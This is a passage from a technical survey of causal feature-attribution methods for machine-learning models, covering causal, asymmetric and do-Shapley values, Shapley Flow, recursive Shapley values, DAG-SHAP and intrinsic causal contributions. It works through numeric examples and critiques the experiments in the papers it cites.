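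The result is weaker when some causes are unobserved. A feature can then have a nonzero value because it is a proxy, meaning an effect of an unobserved direct cause. Cheng and colleagues count this as a correct finding because the proxy stands in for the real cause, but it would be a serious error for someone planning to change the feature. In the earlier example of a network trained without status, education is such a proxy, and its weight of 2.4 would pass their test.

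A proxy can also lead to false findings about other features. If an unobserved cause U and a feature X₁ both affect X₂, then X₂ is a collider. The model holds X₂ fixed while X₁ changes, so X₁ appears to affect the outcome. An analyst can detect this case because X₁ and the outcome are unrelated in the raw data. Analysts have no such test for some other false findings, which arise from longer chains of colliders.

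Cheng and colleagues checked the theorems on random graphs with 40 to 80 variables. When all variables were observed, the features with nonzero values closely matched the true direct causes, with average scores above 90%. Hiding variables that had a proxy or an observed cause among the features lowered the scores to between 84% and 99%. Hiding direct causes that had neither a proxy nor an observed cause among the features lowered them to between 69% and 86%. Their printed formula for the score uses the union of the true causes and the features the method found, which would never give less than 100%. If they meant the intersection, the score is the share of true causes that the method found, and features wrongly identified as causes do not lower it.

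A simulation of car insurance claims shows that the condition on the model is demanding. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest to predict the cost of damage to a car, and both were 98.6% accurate. For the logistic regression, the six features with the largest values all described direct causes, which were the damage to the car and whether it had been stolen. For the random forest, the features ranked fourth to sixth described the severity of the accident and the cost of the other car, which are not direct causes.

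## Shapley values with a causal graph: explaining bicycle-rental forecasts

Marginal Shapley values and the average causal effect method both leave out mediated effects. Heskes, Sijben and two colleagues set out to include them in *Causal Shapley Values*. They keep the Shapley formula and change only the value function:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The analyst sets the features in S to their values in the case being explained, lets the other features respond according to the causal graph, and averages the network's output. Features downstream of S shift, while features upstream keep their usual distribution. In the three-input example, v({X}) is therefore 4, compared with 2 in the marginal version and 10.72 in the conditional version.

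Using a causal graph with Shapley values means explaining the effects of real features, such as education, and setting aside the argument that the entries in a network's input cannot affect one another. The Shapley values still add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A feature with neither a direct nor a mediated effect gets a value of zero.

### Splitting each share

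Heskes and colleagues also divide each share into a direct and a mediated part. Suppose the analyst has already set the features in S and now switches on feature i. The change in the value function is the sum of two differences:

direct part = E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_rest) | do(x_S) ] − E[ f(x_S, Xᵢ, X_rest) | do(x_S) ]

mediated part = E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_rest) | do(x_S, xᵢ) ] − E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_rest) | do(x_S) ]

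The direct part comes from setting the feature to xᵢ in the network's input while keeping the distribution of the remaining features fixed. The mediated part comes from then letting the remaining features respond to xᵢ. An interaction between a feature and its mediator therefore counts as mediated, as in Chen and Lin's definition of the indirect effect.

The table shows the calculation for X when C = 1, X = 2 and M = 3. The three features can enter in six orders.

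| Features set before X | Number of orders | Direct part | Mediated part | Contribution of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| M | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C and M | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Average over the six orders | | 1.60 | 0.87 | 2.47 |

If X enters first, it moves from its average of 0 to 2 and raises M by 1, which adds another 2 to the output. If C is already set to 1, the expected value of X is 0.8, so X adds only the remaining 1.2 and raises M by 0.6. If M is already set to 3, X cannot change it, so the mediated part disappears.

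The same calculation gives C and M a share of 4.27 each, of which 3 is direct for C and all is direct for M. The marginal Shapley values are 3 for C, 2 for X and 6 for M. Using the graph therefore moves about 1.7 of the credit from M to its two causes.

### Why the result is not a causal effect

Intervening to set X to 2 would raise the average output by 4, but the causal Shapley value of X is 2.47. Reddy and colleagues explain in an appendix that the average causal effect of X comes from intervening on X alone, whereas the Shapley formula also intervenes on the features that entered earlier, whether they are causes of X, effects of X or unrelated to it. Only the first row of the table gives the effect of intervening on X alone, and it has a third of the weight. In the other rows, an earlier intervention on C has changed the expected value of X, or an earlier intervention on M has blocked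 X's effect through M.

The same thing happens to M, which affects no other input. Setting M to 3 has a total effect of 6, but M's share is only 4.27 because in some orders C and X have already raised M's expected value.

Descriptions of the method often blur the difference between a feature's share of the prediction and its total effect. Heskes and colleagues write that each contribution aims to estimate the feature's total effect. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) go further in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, writing that the method "strictly isolates the total causal effect" of an intervention on a feature. In the three-input example, the total effects add up to more than the output, so no method whose shares sum to the output could report all three. A causal Shapley value is better read as a share of the prediction, calculated from the effects of many different interventions.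 Someone deciding whether to change X needs its total effect, which is 4 in the example.

### The same data under different graphs

Heskes and colleagues show what the graph contributes by using a two-input model that ignores the first input, f = βX₂, and varying only the causal relation between the inputs. The data look the same in every version, with both inputs averaging zero and the expected value of X₂ given X₁ equal to αX₁. The table uses β = 2 and α = 0.5 for a case with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, where the output is 4. Each cell gives the share of X₁, then the share of X₂.

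| Relation between the features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: X₁ causes X₂ | 0 and 4 | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0.5 and 3.5 |
| Fork: X₂ causes X₁ | 0 and 4 | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0 and 4 |
| Hidden common cause | 0 and 4 | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0 and 4 |
| Each affects the other | 0 and 4 | 0.5 and 3.5 | 0.5 and 3.5 |

In the chain, X₁ could be the season, X₂ the temperature, and the output the number of bicycles rented. Setting the season to 1 raises the expected temperature by 0.5 and the prediction by 1. The season gets credit for this increase in the prediction if it enters before temperature, and no credit if it enters after. Its share is the average over the two orders, 0.5, all of it mediated by temperature.

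In the fork, X₁ is temperature, X₂ is season, and the output is hotel occupancy. Changing the temperature does not change the season, so temperature gets zero attribution. The pair with a hidden common cause could be obesity and sleep apnoea, if a genetic predisposition caused both. Setting one would then not change the other, so X₁ again gets zero. Conditional Shapley values give X₁ the same 0.5 in all four situations, because they depend only on the data.

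Marginal values are also the same in every row. Heskes and colleagues object to them by citing norm theory, a psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. A temperature of 13 degrees is high for a winter day and low for an autumn day, but marginal values compare both days with the same yearly average.

### Features with only a partial order

Analysts rarely know the complete causal graph of a model's inputs, so Heskes and colleagues ask only for a partial order, which is a sequence of groups where earlier groups may affect later ones. The order within each group is unknown. The analyst also has to explain the correlation that often remains within a group after accounting for the earlier groups.

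One possible reason is a hidden common cause. Setting one member of the group then tells us nothing about the others, so the program draws the free members from

P(free members | earlier groups)

The other possibility is that the members affect each other. Setting one then shifts the rest, and the program draws from

P(free members | earlier groups, members already set)

Both are ordinary conditional distributions, which the analyst can estimate from recorded data without an experiment. To compute v(S), the program goes through the groups in causal order, draws values for the features outside S, runs the model on the completed case, and averages the outputs over many repetitions. Putting all the features into one group gives marginal Shapley values if they share a hidden common cause, and conditional Shapley values if they affect each other.

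The pseudocode in the paper's supplement differs slightly from the formula. In a group with a hidden common cause, the pseudocode draws each free member separately, although the formula keeps them correlated. This doesn't change a linear model's average output, but it can change the average if the model multiplies two of them.

The three-input example shows what an analyst loses by knowing only a partial order of the inputs. Suppose the analyst knows that C comes first but not how X and M are related.

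| Assumption | C | X | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full order known: C, then X, then M | 4.27 | 2.47 | 4.27 |
| X and M grouped, hidden common cause | 4.40 | 1.60 | 5.00 |
| X and M grouped, each affects the other | 4.18 | 1.85 | 4.97 |
| No causal links (marginal values) | 3 | 2 | 6 |

If we assume that X and M share a hidden common cause, X keeps its direct part of 1.60 but loses its mediated part. If we assume instead that they affect each other, X regains some credit for raising M but loses some to M for raising X. C gets roughly the right share in both cases, so even partial knowledge of the causal order helps.

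The scheme cannot represent a hidden cause shared by variables in different groups. If C were missing from the records, X would still affect M, but C would also be a hidden confounder of the two. The analyst could put X before M and ignore the confounding, or put them in the same group and ignore the arrow from X to M.

### Bicycle rentals

Heskes and colleagues tested the method on 731 days of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. Their model was an XGBoost ensemble of decision trees, not a neural network. They trained it for 100 rounds on a random 80% of the days and explained its predictions for the rest.

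The model had seven inputs. Trend counted the days since January 2011. Two variables encoded the season as a position on a circle, and one of these, cosyear, ran from −1 on 1 January to +1 on 1 July. The other four were temperature, feels-like temperature, wind speed and humidity. The assumed causal graph placed trend first, then the two seasonal variables, then the four weather variables. It also included a hidden common cause of the seasonal variables and mutual influence among the weather variables.

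The marginal Shapley values attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature. Compared with the causal values, they covered a much narrower range for cosyear and a much wider range for temperature. As in the three-input example, the causal values shifted credit from the mediator to the cause, attributing far more of the high summer rentals and low winter rentals to season.

On 10 October 2012, the temperature was 13 degrees and the model predicted 6,117 rentals. On 3 December 2012, it was 13.27 degrees and the model predicted 6,241. Marginal Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature, while causal Shapley values attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, in different proportions on the two days.

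These explanations can't be checked against a correct answer. Heskes and colleagues argue that theirs are more natural, but say that user studies would have to confirm this. The result also depends on how they modelled the inputs. Trend, the day count, determines the date and therefore the season, so it should receive part of the season's credit. But they approximated the inputs by a multivariate normal distribution, which captures only linear relations. Over two full years, trend has almost no linear relation with cosyear, so their program treats the two as nearly unrelated.

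The software package *shapr* (2025), whose documentation uses the same rental data and ordering, can also estimate the distributions with decision trees or a generative neural network instead of that approximation. These estimates take longer because the program has to sample each group in turn for every set of features.

The supplement includes a small neural network, with five hidden units, that predicts dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Its inputs include age, education, number of copies of the risk gene APOE4, and amyloid beta, a protein that the gene affects. Its causal and marginal Shapley values were similar because the inputs were only weakly related.

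### Restricting the order

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already tried a different way to bring causal knowledge into the Shapley formula. They use the conditional value function and change the weights of the feature orders. The usual formula weights every order equally, so two features that carry the same information get equal shares. Frye and colleagues argue that if one of those features determines the other, we might want to give all the credit to the cause. Their main version uses only the orders in which every known cause comes before its effects.

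In the three-input example, the only such order is C, X, M. C moves the expected output from 0 to 5.8, X moves it to 8.2 and M moves it to 11, so the asymmetric values are 5.8, 2.4 and 2.8. C receives its whole total effect. X receives its total effect of 2 per unit for its own part of 1.2, and M receives 2 per unit for its own part of 1.4. So in a linear network with a fully known order and no hidden causes, asymmetric values divide the output according to where the variation began.

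The conditional averages don't distort the attributions in this example, because every feature's causes enter before it. They do when there is a hidden common cause. Nothing in the graph then determines which order to use, and the method gives the 0.5 and 3.5 in the conditional column of the table of graphs, crediting X₁ with an effect it does not have. Heskes and colleagues point out that restricting the orders and also using interventions fixes this.

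Frye and colleagues applied their method to a network with two hidden layers that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education, occupation and marital status. They averaged the values over many people, so that each feature's total measures its contribution to the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. The network uses sex mostly through features that sex predicts, such as marital status and hours worked. Strictly, the asymmetric value shows how much the network's output can be predicted from sex. It measures the effect of sex only if nothing confounds the relationship between sex and the later features, an assumption that is more plausible for sex than for native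 country.

An analyst can also reverse the order to ask what a cause adds once its consequences are known. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which most women applied to a more competitive department. In one data set, gender mattered only through the choice of department, and 62% of men and 38% of women got in. In another, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. With department entering before gender, the value of gender was close to zero for the network trained on the first data set and clearly above zero for the network trained on the second. Ordinary Shapley values for gender were nonzero in both. (The printed admission formula makes the women's department easier to enter, which would swap the 62% and the 38%, so it probably has a sign error.)

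### Objections to asymmetric values

On the bicycle data, the asymmetric values put most of the weight on cosyear and little on temperature. Whether this is better than an even split depends on the purpose. Heskes and colleagues cite research suggesting that people blame the root cause when events happen in sequence. They also cite research suggesting that people weigh several possible scenarios, which is closer to averaging over all orders.

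A more technical problem is that the asymmetric values can jump when the analyst adds a causal arrow of zero strength. Heskes and colleagues show this with a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent and the output is 1, the ordinary values are 0.25 each. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 0.5, even though the first has no influence on the second. One input alone doesn't help predict the output, so the input added last gets all the credit. The causal Shapley values stay at 0.25 each. The predicted jump also appeared in simulations with trained networks.

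Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that asymmetric values give a cause no share of the effects it produces jointly with its consequences. In the network with the added X·M term, for example, when X is 2, M's own part of 1.4 adds 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 to the output through the product term. This extra output requires both the high X and the high M, but M receives all 2.8 because X always enters first. The objection applies only to networks with interactions, since features in a linear network have no joint effects.

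Sun and colleagues also criticize the symmetric causal values for including orders in which M enters before its causes, as if someone with average C and X had M = 3. M then gets credit for all 3 units, although 1.6 of them came from C and X. They call such an intervention incoherent, which is too strong, because an intervention by definition sets a variable regardless of its causes. But their objection is reasonable if an attribution should credit each feature only for its own part. Their own method assigns credit to the arrows between features to avoid both problems.

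### When hidden causes make the values unknowable

In 2022 Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues introduced do-Shapley values, which use the same formula as causal Shapley values for a broader purpose:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Y can be a network's output or a real outcome, such as a patient's pain, produced by a process that nobody can inspect. Witter and colleagues treat "output" and "outcome" as synonyms. Hidden confounding is a more serious problem for real outcomes, because a hidden variable may affect both a feature and the outcome, whereas a network's output depends only on its inputs.

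The analyst then has to check whether v(S) is identifiable, meaning that the causal graph and the distribution of the recorded variables determine it uniquely. Suppose that an unrecorded variable C affects both X and the outcome. Two causal models can then fit the recorded data equally well, however much is collected, but give different predictions for what would happen if someone set X to 2.

An analyst can sometimes estimate the effect of X on the outcome even when a hidden variable affects both. Suppose that X affects the outcome only through M, and that nothing hidden affects M. The analyst can then estimate the effect of X on M without adjustment, estimate the effect of M on the outcome by adjusting for X, and combine the two.

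Shpitser and Pearl published an algorithm in 2006 that decides whether the effect of setting a given group of features is identifiable. A Shapley value may need this check for every possible group, and seven features form 128 groups. If an analyst checked the groups one by one during the computation, a failure near the end could waste all the work. Witter and colleagues prove that a do-Shapley value is identifiable if and only if v({j}) is identifiable for every feature j, so seven single-feature checks are enough.

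The theorem covers only the features that affect the outcome, since the others have a value of zero. If one of these features is unidentifiable, the values of all the others are too, because each averages over sets that include it. The analyst then needs further assumptions, for example about the form of the equations, or an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through that feature and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. The checks can show that a hidden common cause in the graph does not prevent identification. They assume that the graph is correct, however, so they cannot detect a hidden cause that the analyst left out.

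Witter and colleagues also found a way to compute the values faster. If X₁ affects the outcome only through X₃, setting both has the same effect as setting X₃ alone, so the program needs to evaluate only one of these two sets. They applied this to 156 tabular datasets, with causal graphs learned from the data, and the number of distinct feature sets was often far below the maximum. The method doesn't reduce the computation for an ordinary neural network if every input has its own arrow to the output, because no feature can block all the paths from another. The program still has to evaluate all eight sets in the three-input example, and all 128 for a network with seven inputs.

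## Credit for each link between inputs: Shapley Flow and DAG-SHAP

A single score per input feature doesn't show the routes by which the feature affects the output. In the three-input example, 1.6 of C's total effect of 5.8 per unit passes through X, either straight to the output or by way of M. If C is socioeconomic status and X is education, making schooling independent of status would remove this 1.6 and leave the other 4.2. Splitting C's score into a direct and a mediated part still doesn't isolate the 1.6, because the mediated part of 2.8 also includes the route that goes straight from C to M.

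Several researchers have therefore given credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of to the features.

### Changing what one arrow carries

We can think of an arrow as a channel that carries the current value of a cause to its effect. Setting C to 1 by hand changes what all of C's arrows carry. Intervening on the arrow from C to X changes only what that arrow carries, so we compute X as if C were 1, while the arrows from C to M and to the output still carry C's actual value. In the example, X then averages 0.8 and M averages 0.4, so the average output rises by 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Setting C itself to 1 would raise it by 5.8.

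The change in X still spreads to everything downstream of X, so intervening on this arrow measures both routes through X together. Separating them is much harder.

### Shapley Flow

The first generalization of Shapley values from features to arrows, to its inventors' knowledge, came from Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*. Their method compares the case to be explained with a reference case. All arrows carry reference values at first, and the program switches them to actual values as follows:

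1. It starts at a source, meaning a variable with no causes in the graph, and gives it its actual value.
2. It picks one of the arrows out of that variable and recomputes the variable at the other end.
3. It continues along an arrow out of the recomputed variable, and so on until it reaches the output.
4. It credits the change in the output to every arrow on the path it has just followed.
5. It goes back to the last variable that still has unused arrows and repeats the process from there.

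The program averages the credits over all the orders in which it could pick the arrows, or over a random sample of orders. The averaging matters when inputs can substitute for each other. If a function outputs 1 when either of two inputs is 1, and both are 1, removing either arrow alone doesn't change the output, so a method that only removed each arrow by itself would credit neither.

Wang and colleagues derive the method from axioms about cuts. A cut divides the graph in two, with the sources on one side and the output on the other. For every cut, the credits of the arrows that cross it must add up to the difference between the two outputs. An arrow that crosses two cuts must have the same credit in both. An arrow that never changes the output must get zero, and the credits for a sum of two models must be the sums of their credits. Wang and colleagues prove that only Shapley Flow satisfies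 all these axioms. The axioms imply that the total credit on the arrows into a variable equals the total credit on the arrows out of it.

In the three-input example, suppose the reference case has average values and each feature's own part is a separate source. The arrows into the output from C, X and M then get credits of 3, 2 and 6, which are the marginal Shapley values. At the other end of the graph, C gets 5.8, the own part of X gets 2.4 and the own part of M gets 2.8, which are the asymmetric Shapley values. Both sets add up to 11. In the view of Wang and colleagues, the two sides in the dispute about which kind of Shapley value is right put the boundary of the "model" in different places, one next to the network and the other next to the sources.

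Shapley Flow was first tested on linear models, where the correct direct and total effects can be calculated. It made no errors. Marginal Shapley values were right about direct effects and wrong about total effects, while asymmetric Shapley values had errors in both. This confirms that the program works, but it is weak evidence for the method, because Shapley Flow's credits equal those effects by construction in a linear model.

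They also explained a model that predicts survival from 18 measurements of 9,932 people in a US health survey. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, the marginal Shapley value of age was 0.10, where positive values mean higher mortality. The asymmetric value was 0.16 because it also includes age's effect through blood pressure. The conditional value was −0.26, which makes being older look protective. People with this person's magnesium level are on average older than 40, so learning the person's age lowers the predicted risk. C has a negative conditional value in the three-input example for the same reason. Wang and colleagues drew the causal graph by hand and call it an oversimplification, so these results illustrate the method without establishing what affects survival.

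### Recursive Shapley values

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, divide the credit from the top of the graph down. In their example, two sources, X₁ and X₂, both change from 0 to 1. The other variables are X₃ = 5X₁, X₄ = X₂ and X₅ = X₂, and the output is X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄ + 2X₅, which rises from 0 to 10. An ordinary Shapley calculation first divides the 10 between the sources, giving 6 to X₁ and 4 to X₂. The method then calculates how much credit X₁ would have received if its arrow to X₃ had not carried the change. The result is 1, so that arrow gets 5 and the direct arrow from X₁ to the output gets 1. The same calculation at X₂ gives 2 to each of its arrows, and the process continues down the graph.

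This method is also provably the only one that satisfies its axioms, which are slightly different. They require that the credit entering each variable equals the credit leaving it, redundant arrows get zero credit, equivalent arrows get equal credit, and credits are linear in the model.

In a linear model, the results match the path-specific effects described earlier, but they differ when inputs interact. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) shows this with a mediator X₂ = X₁ and an output X₁ × X₂. When X₁ goes from 0 to 1, the output also goes from 0 to 1, but the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero because changing X₁ along only one route leaves the output at 0. Recursive Shapley values assign half of the change to each route.

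Singal and Michailidis average over the noise terms and give them no credit. They explain how a change at the sources spreads, so in the three-input example their method would divide only the 5.8 that comes from C. It would leave out the remaining 5.2, which comes from the own parts of X and M. An analyst could include that amount by making the noise terms sources too, since the framework allows any number of independent sources.

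### DAG-SHAP

Sun and colleagues wanted one set of arrow credits that adds up to the prediction across the whole graph, and not just across each cut. Their method, DAG-SHAP (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph), uses the value function

v(S) = E[ f | do(each arrow in S carries its cause's value in the case) ]

An arrow's credit is the increase in v when we add it to the arrows already set, averaged over all valid orders. In a valid order, every arrow into a feature comes before every arrow out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the credits of its outgoing arrows.

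For the case C = 1, X = 2, M = 3, the arrow from C to X raises the expected value of X from 0 to 0.8, which adds 0.8 directly and 0.8 through M. The arrow from X to the output comes later, when the expected value of X is already 0.8, so it adds only the remaining 1.2. The table compares these credits with Shapley Flow's.

| Arrow | Shapley Flow | DAG-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| C → output | 3 | 3 |
| C → X | 1.6 | 1.6 |
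| C → M | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| X → output | 2 | 1.2 |
| X → M | 2 | 1.2 |
| M → output | 6 | 2.8 |
| own part of X → X | 2.4 | not in the graph |
| own part of M → M | 2.8 | not in the graph |

The six DAG-SHAP credits add up to 11, and the feature scores are 5.8 for C, 2.4 for X and 2.8 for M. These scores equal the asymmetric Shapley values, as they always do in a linear network with a known order.

The two methods measure different things about an arrow. If education stopped affecting job level, M would respond to the average X of 0 instead of this person's 2, so M would fall from 3 to 2 and the output from 11 to 9. Shapley Flow's credit of 2 for the arrow from X to M is therefore the effect of breaking that link. DAG-SHAP gives the arrow only 1.2 because it has already credited the other 0.8 to C.

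To estimate v(S), the program starts with a random case from the data and goes through the arrows in a valid order. Arrows in S carry the values from the case being explained, and the others carry the values the program has drawn so far. Once all the arrows into a feature have values, the program draws that feature's value from its conditional distribution, which a separate neural network estimates from the data.

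The published procedure finds valid orders by shuffling all the arrows and discarding any result that breaks the rule. This works well in the three-input example, where 66 of the 720 possible orders are valid. But Sun and colleagues also report a test with 100 features and 200 arrows, which took 57.5 seconds for 128 orders on 128 processor threads. The graph consisted of 25 copies of a smaller one in which one shuffle in nine is valid, so a shuffle of the full graph would be valid about once in 10²⁴ attempts. They must therefore have used a program that builds valid orders directly.

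### A feature's own part in the earlier methods

Sun and colleagues judge attribution methods by four properties:

- causality, meaning that scores depend on interventions and not on correlations
- efficiency, meaning that the feature scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline
- externality, meaning that a feature shares in the effects it produces jointly with its descendants
- exogeneity, meaning that a feature gets credit only for its own part

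They claim that only DAG-SHAP has all four. In their comparison, Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values lack exogeneity because both assume that only variables without incoming arrows contribute anything of their own.

This criticism is wrong for Shapley Flow. Wang and colleagues attach an independent noise term to every feature in their survey data, and their uniqueness proof also relies on such terms. The noise terms are sources, so they receive credit. In the three-input example, they receive exactly the 2.4 and 2.8 that DAG-SHAP gives to X and M. The criticism applies to recursive Shapley values as published, but adding noise terms would fix that.

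Whether the criticism about efficiency holds depends on which credits we add up. Wang and colleagues define a feature's importance as the sum of the credits on its outgoing arrows. In the example, this gives the total effects, which add up to more than the output. The credits of the sources alone add up to the output.

We need the network with the added X·M term to compare the methods on externality. Its output of 17 is 16.02 above its average prediction of 0.98, and the product term accounts for 5.02 of that difference. The table shows how three methods divide the 5.02. The Shapley Flow values are the credits of the sources, averaged over reference cases from the population.

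| Method | C | X | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0 | 2.22 | 2.80 |
| DAG-SHAP | 0.20 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| Shapley Flow, with own parts as sources | 1.40 | 2.22 | 1.40 |

Asymmetric values give M all of the 2.8 that its own part of 1.4 adds through the product. DAG-SHAP gives M less in 18 of the 66 orders. In those orders, M's arrow to the output comes before X's, so X still has its expected value of 0.8 and M's arrow adds only 1.12. Shapley Flow divides the 2.8 equally between M's own part and the causes it interacts with. So by Sun and colleagues' own criterion, Shapley Flow with noise terms shares joint effects more fully than DAG-SHAP does. DAG-SHAP's shares also depend on how many arrows the graph has, because the arrows determine which orders are valid.

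The advantage of DAG-SHAP is that it needs only the causal graph and the conditional distribution of each feature given its causes, while Shapley Flow with noise terms also needs the equations that compute each feature from its causes and noise. Wang and colleagues take the noise to be the difference between a feature's predicted and actual value. For a categorical feature, they draw a random number from the range that would have produced the observed category. These are assumptions, and different equations can fit the same data.

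In Zhao's example, X₁ and X₂ are random signs and the output is X₂. The credit Shapley Flow gives X₁ depends on the equation used for X₂. When X₁ and X₂ are both 1, X₁ gets 0 if X₂ is an independent random sign, and 0.5 if X₂ is X₁ times another random sign. DAG-SHAP gives 0 to X₁ and 1 to X₂ under both equations.

### An example with an inconsistent baseline

Sun and colleagues use a small example to argue for intervening on arrows instead of features. X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus independent noise that is also uniform between 0 and 1, and the output is the larger of X₁ and X₂. They attribute the output for X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2. Intervening on features, as causal Shapley values do, gives 3/4 to X₁ and 5/4 to X₂, while intervening on arrows gives 3/2 to X₁ and 1/2 to X₂. They prefer the second result because they conclude that X₁ should get more credit than X₂, since it also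 influences X₂.

Their baseline is the output at X₁ = X₂ = 0, which is 0. But when they set X₁ to 1, they set the noise in X₂ to its average value of 1/2, so the expected output rises to 3/2. X₁ gets credit for the extra 1/2, even though it comes from the noise. DAG-SHAP's definition uses the expected prediction as the baseline, which is 1 here.

| Baseline | Intervening on features: X₁ and X₂ | Intervening on arrows: X₁ and X₂ |
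|---|---|---|
| As published: output 0, noise averaged | 3/4 and 5/4 | 3/2 and 1/2 |
| Expected prediction | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| X₁ and noise both 0 | 1/2 and 3/2 | 1 and 1 |

With either consistent baseline, intervening on arrows still moves credit from X₂ to X₁, but the two end up equal. This makes sense, because each feature's own part is 1 and the output is the sum of the two. (One intermediate value in the published calculation is also wrong. The expected output when only the arrow from X₁ to the output carries a 1 is 7/6, not 5/4. The feature totals are the same either way.)

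### The experiments on DAG-SHAP

Sun and colleagues needed correct attributions to measure accuracy against, so they split each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, computed asymmetric causal Shapley values for the copies, and added them up. They did this for three data sets. In the synthetic one, X₁ and X₂ both affect X₃ and X₄, and the output is X₁X₃ + X₂X₄. The others were US census data on whether people earn more than $50,000, and labour market data that relate wages to IQ, education and years in the current job. The table gives each method's mean absolute error.

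| Data and model | DAG-SHAP | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neural network | 6.84 | 19.80 | 31.02 | 58.75 | 78.92 |
| Synthetic, XGBoost | 4.21 | 21.30 | 32.15 | 33.98 | 94.09 |
| Census, neural network | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Census, XGBoost | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 0.52 | 2.11 |
| Wages, neural network | 0.08 | 0.27 | 2.44 | 0.52 | 1.76 |
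| Wages, XGBoost | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

DAG-SHAP has the lowest error in every row, but the benchmark almost guarantees this. When every copy has a single outgoing arrow, ordering the copies is the same as ordering the arrows, so the benchmark is essentially DAG-SHAP computed in another way. The other methods' errors show how far their results are from DAG-SHAP's, but they are not evidence that DAG-SHAP's explanations are better.

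Part of DAG-SHAP's error is sampling noise, because each attribution used only 200 random orders. Sun and colleagues ran every method twice and subtracted the difference between the runs from each method's error. This lowered DAG-SHAP's error for the neural network on the synthetic data from 6.84 to 3.12, and DAG-SHAP remained closest to the benchmark on all three data sets.

The DAG-SHAP paper leaves Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values out of its experiments because every feature in its data has a part that the other features don't determine. Wang and colleagues had already handled such data with noise terms, so the experiments lack the most informative comparison.

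### Path effects that no data can reveal

Separating the two routes that start with the arrow from C to X raises a problem that arrow credits avoid. To isolate the route from C through X and M, we need M to respond to the education a person would have at the higher status, while the network still receives the education she would have at the lower status. X must therefore take both values at once for the same person. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl called such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story.

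In the linear network this causes no difficulty, and the effect of the route is 0.8 for a one-unit rise in C. With the added X·M term, the output contains the product of the two values of X, so the effect depends on how they are related within each person. The data show how X is distributed among people with C = 0 and among people with C = 1, but never both values for one person. Suppose that X's own part has a symmetric distribution. The following assumptions then fit the data equally well:

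| How a person's own part of X at C = 0 relates to that at C = 1 | Effect of the route C → X → M → output |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.80 |
| Unrelated | 0.62 |
| Equal size, opposite sign | 0.44 |

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studies a slightly different quantity as a substitute. It replaces one of the two conflicting values with a random draw, the "recanting twin", from people with the same background. Researchers can estimate this quantity from data, and in the example it is 0.8 under all three assumptions.

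Le and colleagues prove that the substitute equals the true path effect if the outcome is linear and the two intermediate variables do not interact. In simulations without these conditions, they compared the two effects across 320 settings in four scenarios. The two effects ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56% of comparisons and had opposite signs in 5% to 43%. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the two values of the recanting witness, which nobody can observe.

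DAG-SHAP avoids the problem because it never needs a value that X would have had under another status. Once set, the arrow from X to M carries the 2 in this person's record. The distribution after an intervention on the arrows in S is

P(features | do(arrows in S)) = product over features of P(feature | its causes)

where the recorded value replaces each cause whose arrow is in S. Every factor is an ordinary conditional distribution. An analyst can estimate all of them from recorded data, provided that the graph is correct and the features share no hidden causes.

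In exchange, DAG-SHAP does not compute a separate credit for the route from C through X to M. That route's 0.8 is included in the 1.6 for the arrow from C to X. Shapley Flow can compute a credit for each path because it keeps a person's noise term unchanged when C changes, which is the assumption in the first row of the table.

### Crediting only a feature's own part

Arrow credits explain a single prediction, whereas intrinsic causal contributions explain why predictions vary across a population. They credit each feature only for the variation it adds beyond what it inherits from its causes. Janzing and colleagues proposed the idea in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2024), and Saha, Rathore and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

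The players in the Shapley calculation are now the own parts of the features. The value of a group of own parts is the amount by which knowing them reduces the uncertainty about the output, which the analyst can measure as variance or entropy. In the three-input example, we can rewrite the output as

f = 5.8 × C + 2 × (own part of X) + 2 × (own part of M)

The three terms are independent, with variances of 33.64, 1.44 and 1.00, so C accounts for about 93% of the output's variance, X for 4% and M for 3%. Saha and colleagues connect these contributions to Sobol' indices, a standard way of dividing a function's variance among independent inputs. Computing Sobol' indices as if the features C, X and M were themselves independent would give about 59% to C and 35% to M, because M would get credit for variation it only passes on.

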